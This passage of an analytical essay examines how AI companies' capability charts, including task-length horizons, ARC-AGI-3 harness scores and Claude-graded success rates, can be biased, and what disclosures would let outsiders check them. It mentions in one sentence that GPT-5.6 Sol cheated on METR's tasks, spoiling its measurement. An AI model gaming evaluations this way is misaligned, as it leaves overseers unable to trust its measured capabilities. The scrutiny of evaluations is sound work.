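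Random errors in the estimates of task length can also make the success curve look shallower than it is. If OpenAI puts some one-hour and some eight-hour tasks in the group of two to four hours, the groups become more alike. The shallower curve shortens the 80% horizon in particular. But the errors would have shortened it in both March and October, so they can explain a low horizon better than slow growth.

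The difference in speed between insiders and newcomers can't explain the slow growth either. If insiders are faster by a constant factor, the slope doesn't change. If their advantage shrinks on longer tasks, horizons measured in insiders' time should grow faster than METR's, but Naam finds that they grow more slowly at the 80% success rate.

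## Why charts published by AI companies may be biased

Outsiders see only the logs, scores and polls that AI companies choose to publish. A company's interest in showing a steep or flat line is a good reason to check its chart, but it doesn't make the chart wrong. That interest can distort the chart only through a choice of models, settings or grading that moves the data points. Like a measurement error, such a choice can create or hide a bend only if its effect changes along the line.

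### What companies gain from steep curves and from flat ones

Anthropic says each new version of Claude has boosted its sales, and *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of a recent quarter's revenue. A company in that position has to persuade customers several times a year that its latest model is much better than the one before. It also has to pay for the next model, and since late 2025 Anthropic has committed to spending at least $417 billion on renting chips and servers, regardless of its sales.

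Investors are another audience. According to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026), some of them valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion as it prepared to list its shares, down from roughly $2 trillion a week earlier. When valuations shift that fast, evidence of rapid progress is worth a lot of money. Top scores also help companies hire engineers and researchers, as Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*.

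Safety commitments and the prospect of regulation give AI companies a reason to make their progress look slower. Anthropic had promised stronger security once its pace of progress doubled, so a figure below two postponed that expense. The public version of its August risk report gave a figure below two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version expressed more uncertainty. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall figure could plausibly exceed two. The public version omitted that last remark. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

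An earlier report had erred in the same direction. In February, Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, based partly on a staff survey. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one, and that the sample was too small to provide much evidence. METR still agreed with the conclusion, based on other evidence.

The same company can therefore have reasons to publish a steep chart in June and a cautious estimate in August. A third possible motive is to persuade governments to prepare for a slowdown, which also requires showing that progress is fast. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message* suggests that Anthropic's June warning was marketing and an argument for more computing power. That may be true, but readers still have to check each figure.

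### Choosing the models and the success rate

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, uses three Claude models to illustrate how fast task lengths have grown. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete tasks of about four minutes. A year later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet managed tasks of about an hour and a half, and a year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 managed tasks of 12 hours. Task length doubled 7.5 times in 23 months, or once every 3.1 months.

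That rate depends heavily on the starting point. A year before Claude Opus 3, GPT-4 had already reached 3.5 minutes, so the frontier had barely moved in between. A line from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 has a doubling time of 4.5 months. Showing only Claude models is natural for Anthropic, but it starts the line at the end of a flat stretch. The company says task length doubles "roughly every four months", which is slower than its own examples imply.

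One of the three values is also wrong, or at least isn't METR's. The piece puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 90 minutes, while METR puts it at 60. Using 90 makes growth appear to slow from a doubling every 2.6 months in the first year to one every 3.8 months in the second. With METR's value, the doubling times are almost the same, at 3.0 and 3.2 months. The error weakens the piece's own warning of acceleration, so carelessness explains it better than salesmanship.

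Anthropic describes these as the lengths of tasks that models can "reliably complete on their own", and explains in a footnote that METR's measure uses a success rate of 50% and that the trend looks the same at 80%. The long-run slope is roughly the same, but the horizons are much shorter at 80%. Opus 4.6 has an 80% horizon of 63 minutes, an eleventh of its 50% horizon, and most people would expect "reliably" to mean something closer to the shorter figure.

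A company can also choose a version of the model that nobody else can use. In 2025 critics accused Meta of publishing scores from an internal build of Llama 4. Meta denied artificially boosting them, but Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later admitted the company had "fudged" the results, as Forlini recounts.

### Quoting running time as task length

In late 2025 Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could work on its own for more than 30 hours, and described it building a chat application similar to Slack. The model's 50% horizon on METR's first suite was about two hours. These figures don't conflict, because Anthropic reported how long the model ran, while METR's horizon is based on how long a person would need. Anthropic's figure would be the same whether a programmer needed ten hours to build the application or a hundred.

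Even if the application would have taken a person 30 hours, one success is weak evidence of the model's horizon. For a model with a two-hour horizon and a typical slope, METR's curve predicts success on about 9% of 30-hour tasks, so a company that tried a dozen such projects could expect about one good demonstration. Rodriguez nevertheless uses the 30 hours to illustrate two years of progress, which shows how easily such a number gets presented alongside real measurements.

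Anthropic makes a related mistake with METR's result. It writes that METR found Claude Mythos Preview "could work for 'at least' 16 hours", but 16 hours is how long the tasks would take a person. Journalists make similar mistakes. OpenAI reported in September that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every workday of human labour, and Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described this as more than three days of research output. But agents could run for three days and produce only what a person could have done in an afternoon.

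Estimates in human time can also mislead if a company adds up many small jobs. Anthropic reports that Claude shipped over 800 fixes for a class of errors in April 2026, and that the engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years. Four years is about 8,000 working hours, or about ten hours per fix. On METR's definition, this is evidence that the model can do many ten-hour tasks, not that it has a four-year time horizon.

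### Tuning the harness and the effort

The clearest documented case concerns ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. Its creator, the ARC Prize Foundation, tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, in which the model chooses which notes to keep, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The other uses features OpenAI built to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in the other. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, uses 99.9% as its headline figure.

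The higher score cost less to achieve, about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the lower one. With reasoning switched off, Astra still scored 96.7% in the harness that used OpenAI's features.

OpenAI had already defended its approach in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The paper describes how the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once it grew too long, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out each game repeatedly. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed long conversations, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens. Both settings are standard in ChatGPT and Codex, so OpenAI's harness is closer to what customers use.

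That is a good argument for the 99.9% score, but it doesn't justify comparing it with an older score from a different harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% had spread widely, including in its own earlier coverage. Sol's score came from the standard harness, in which Astra scored 62.7%.

A change of harness can create a jump in capability indices such as the ECI, which work with the logarithm of the odds of success. On that scale, Astra is 3.0 units above Sol if both use the standard harness and 9.4 units above if only Astra gets the better one. Part of the difference is noise near the top of the benchmark, since a score of 98.6% for Astra would reduce the 9.4-unit gap to 6.7, which is still more than double the gap when both use the standard harness.

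In its draft for journalists, OpenAI gave Astra's score as 98.6%, which matches ARC Prize's result at the maximum reasoning effort. The published 99.9% matches ARC Prize's result at a lower setting. OpenAI states in its announcement that scores are "the maximum at any effort", so it may simply have picked the best of six scores. If the settings are really equally good and each score has a random error of two points, the best of six will be about 2.5 points too high on average. A company that tests more settings with each new model will get a slightly steeper line from luck alone.

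More computing power can have a much larger effect. A bigger token budget raised one of Lyptus's time horizons for cybersecurity tasks from 3.1 hours to 10.5. OpenAI briefly gave an older model, Sol, this kind of advantage. It changed Sol's score on its version of ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, from 5.5% to 11.5%, then explained that the higher score used a reasoning level it doesn't sell. The higher score made the improvement from Sol to Astra look smaller.

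Forlini found this and several other changes by comparing archived copies of the announcement. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Astra's score stayed at 97.6% while the figure for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Astra's lead therefore went from about 10 points to 20 and then to 15 within two days, though the models hadn't changed. Two Anthropic scores on a healthcare test went up. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points and that it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimates.

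### Using Claude to judge Claude

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which estimates that Claude led 26% of research in August, relies partly on ratings by Claude. Two charts in the June piece also use Claude as a judge. In one, Claude judges whether coding sessions at Anthropic clearly succeeded without the user having to correct the model. The success rate on the most open-ended problems rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026.

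A lenient judge raises all the points, but doesn't bend the line if it stays equally lenient. However, newer models may make mistakes that are harder to spot. Suppose half of all sessions really succeed in both months. If the judge misses a fifth of the failures in the first month and two-fifths in the second, measured success rises from 60% to 70% with no real improvement. Such an error couldn't account for a rise of 50 points, though a change in what staff asked Claude to do might account for some of it. Anthropic warns that changes in workload can move the success rate in the short term.

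For the other chart, Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone in an unhelpful direction. It gave Claude models the work up to that point and asked them for a next step. A separate Claude, given the outcome of the session, then chose between the model's suggestion and the researcher's. It chose Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion in 51% of comparisons and Mythos Preview's in 64%. Each figure has a standard error of about four points, so the improvement is probably real but could be half as large.

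Anthropic also checked the judge on 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well. The judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, so it doesn't automatically side with Claude against people. But this check can't show whether the judge favours newer Claude models over older ones, which is the bias that matters for the slope. Testing for that would require human experts to grade a sample of the same suggestions without knowing which model had made them.

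### What outsiders can check in Anthropic's June charts

| Figure in the June piece | Who measured or judged it | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Task lengths from 4 minutes to 12 hours | METR | The values, against METR's own results |
| Training code made 3 times faster, later 52 times | Anthropic | Nothing without the starting code and the tests |
| Eightfold code per engineer | Anthropic | Nothing without its code records |
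| Fourfold output with Mythos Preview | 130 employees, judging themselves | The survey method, but not the answers |
| 76% success on open-ended problems | Claude | Nothing without the sessions |
| Better next step than the human in 64% of cases | Claude | Nothing without the 129 moments |

The most dramatic of these figures is the speed-up of training code. Anthropic gives each model it releases a program that trains a small AI system, and asks the model to make the program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged a roughly threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

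Speed-ups multiply, so halvings of the running time are a fairer unit than the raw multiples of 3 and 52, which look like a take-off when plotted. Opus 4 achieved 1.6 halvings, Mythos Preview 5.7 and the person two. If every halving took a person as long as those two did, Mythos Preview's result would equal 11 to 23 hours of human work, which fits METR's figure of 16 hours for the same model. Opus 4's would equal three to six hours, so the growth over eleven months would be 3.6 times, much less than METR's ninefold for the same pair. The real growth is probably greater, because later halvings tend to be harder, but nobody has published how long a person would need for a 52-fold speed-up. Anthropic warns readers not to anchor on the absolute multiple or read it as a speed-up of real training.

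Anthropic also calls the eightfold increase in the amount of code "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". The baseline is unclear too. Anthropic gives the same eightfold figure when comparing the second quarter of 2026 with 2024 and when comparing recent output with 2021–2025, even though it says that output per engineer had begun to climb in 2025.

The survey may be unreliable because people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. The Indian Express describes a randomised trial by METR in which developers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster when they were 19% slower. METR later estimated that the tools had begun to make developers about 20% faster. Anthropic cites such research in a footnote and expects the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold.

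The piece also makes two statements about the trend that seem to conflict. Anthropic first says that progress is accelerating, from a doubling every seven months to one every four. Later, discussing whether the exponential might turn into an S-curve, it writes that "we have not yet seen that curve bend", meaning bend downward. But a lasting change from seven months to four would be an upward bend. In the piece, only METR's data supports such a change, because Anthropic's own charts cover too short a period, or use units too far removed from working time, to test it.

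### Why company data are still needed

Only AI companies have data on their unreleased models and records of how agents perform on their researchers' real work. METR needed Anthropic's internal scores to try to distinguish a one-off jump at Mythos from a lasting change of pace. Outsiders who ignored everything companies publish would have late and incomplete information about the models that matter most for detecting a new bend.

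AI companies do publish some unflattering data. In its September post, OpenAI reported how often its agents needed human help and how little high-level planning researchers handed over to them. It could have left both out if it only wanted to show a steep curve. Naam based his case against the benchmarks on figures from OpenAI and Google, and he calls Anthropic irresponsible for not publishing comparable data. But OpenAI released the September figures alongside its announcement that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, so its candour about the details doesn't prove that the overall picture is neutral.

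Independent evaluators have their own ties to the companies. METR receives free tokens from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and others, which matters because testing is expensive. The costs ARC Prize lists for 12 runs of GPT-6 Astra total about $358,000. Anthropic also supplied free tokens for METR's study of the company, and METR used them mostly for data analysis, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

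A company that dislikes an evaluator's findings could refuse it access next time. This risk doesn't seem to have stopped METR from criticising companies, since it criticised Anthropic's risk reports in both May and November. But depending on companies can still affect METR's measurements. When cheating made its time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol unusable, METR relied partly on OpenAI's scores to judge how capable the model was.

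AI companies can also fund the benchmarks used to test their models. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, on which its o3 model scored just over 25% when earlier models scored less than 2%. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI apparently told Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, to keep the funding secret until o3 was unveiled. People judging the score should have been told who paid for the test, though the funding doesn't show that the score was wrong.

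### Whether the gaps run one way

Few models have both a company figure and an independent one for the same measure. The table lists the cases most relevant to these charts.

| Measure | Company's figure | Independent figure | Company's figure is |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, with OpenAI's features | 99.9% | 99.9% | the same |
| GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, headline against standard harness | 99.9% | 62.7% | higher |
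| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 50% horizon | about 90 min | 60 min | higher |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 50% horizon | 12 h | 12 h | the same |
| Speed-up on Anthropic's capability index | at least 1.5, then 1.7 | 1.9 | lower |
| Indicator in Anthropic's August risk report | less than 2 | 1.97 | lower in wording only |

OpenAI's headline figure is higher and the figure in Anthropic's risk report is lower, as you would expect from their motives. But Anthropic's two lower estimates of its speed-up, which thezvi traces to the technical reports on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, predate METR's newest data. METR's estimates also vary with the comparison. Bot Mutiny reports 1.4 when METR included every developer's models, and a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different ways of doing the analysis. Anthropic's 1.7 is well inside that range.

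The company's score and ARC Prize's match when the model and settings are the same. The large gap on ARC-AGI-3 comes from the choice of harness, so an outsider who knows the settings can correct for it. A result from a different test can't be used to check the company's score. OpenAI reports a hallucination rate of 4.2% for Astra on its internal benchmark, while The Next Web cites 51% on a benchmark by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Both could be accurate, because the questions and scoring differ.

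### What a company would have to disclose

For every dot on a chart, the company should report the exact model version, harness, reasoning effort, token budget and number of attempts. If any of these changed between two dots, it should also run the older model with the new settings, as METR did when it moved to a new testing platform. For ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI would have to publish Sol's score on the semi-private games in the harness in which Astra scored 99.9%. ARC Prize now plans to report results from both harnesses, clearly labelled.

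The company should also list every model it tested, including those it left off the chart, and explain how it chose which ones to show. Outsiders could then see whether a bend would disappear if the chart started at a different date or included one more weak model.

Companies have a good reason to keep test questions secret, because future models might learn the answers. They could still publish a table with one row per attempt, giving the model, the length of the task, whether that length came from a timed person or an estimate, and whether the attempt succeeded. Anyone could then calculate the 50% and 80% horizons, leave out the longest tasks and repeat the tests for a change of slope. By contrast, two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that the technical report doesn't even give the number of test items in OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark.

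If a company uses an AI model to grade results, it should use the same grader for the whole chart, or regrade the old results whenever it changes the grader. It should also have people grade a random sample from each period and publish how often they disagreed with the grader. A rising disagreement rate would show that the grading has drifted, which can create a false trend.

Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, isn't surprised that scores change in the last days before a launch, but he wants companies to say what changed in the test whenever they revise a score. Companies should also disclose who paid for a benchmark and who could see its questions beforehand.

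Some information, such as the details of training methods, will remain confidential, but an evaluator can still inspect it and report whether it supports the chart. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know what kinds are missing. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes another method, an "assurance checklist" of questions that OpenAI answered before releasing GPT-5. The answers made METR more confident that its measurements of the model were not misleading.
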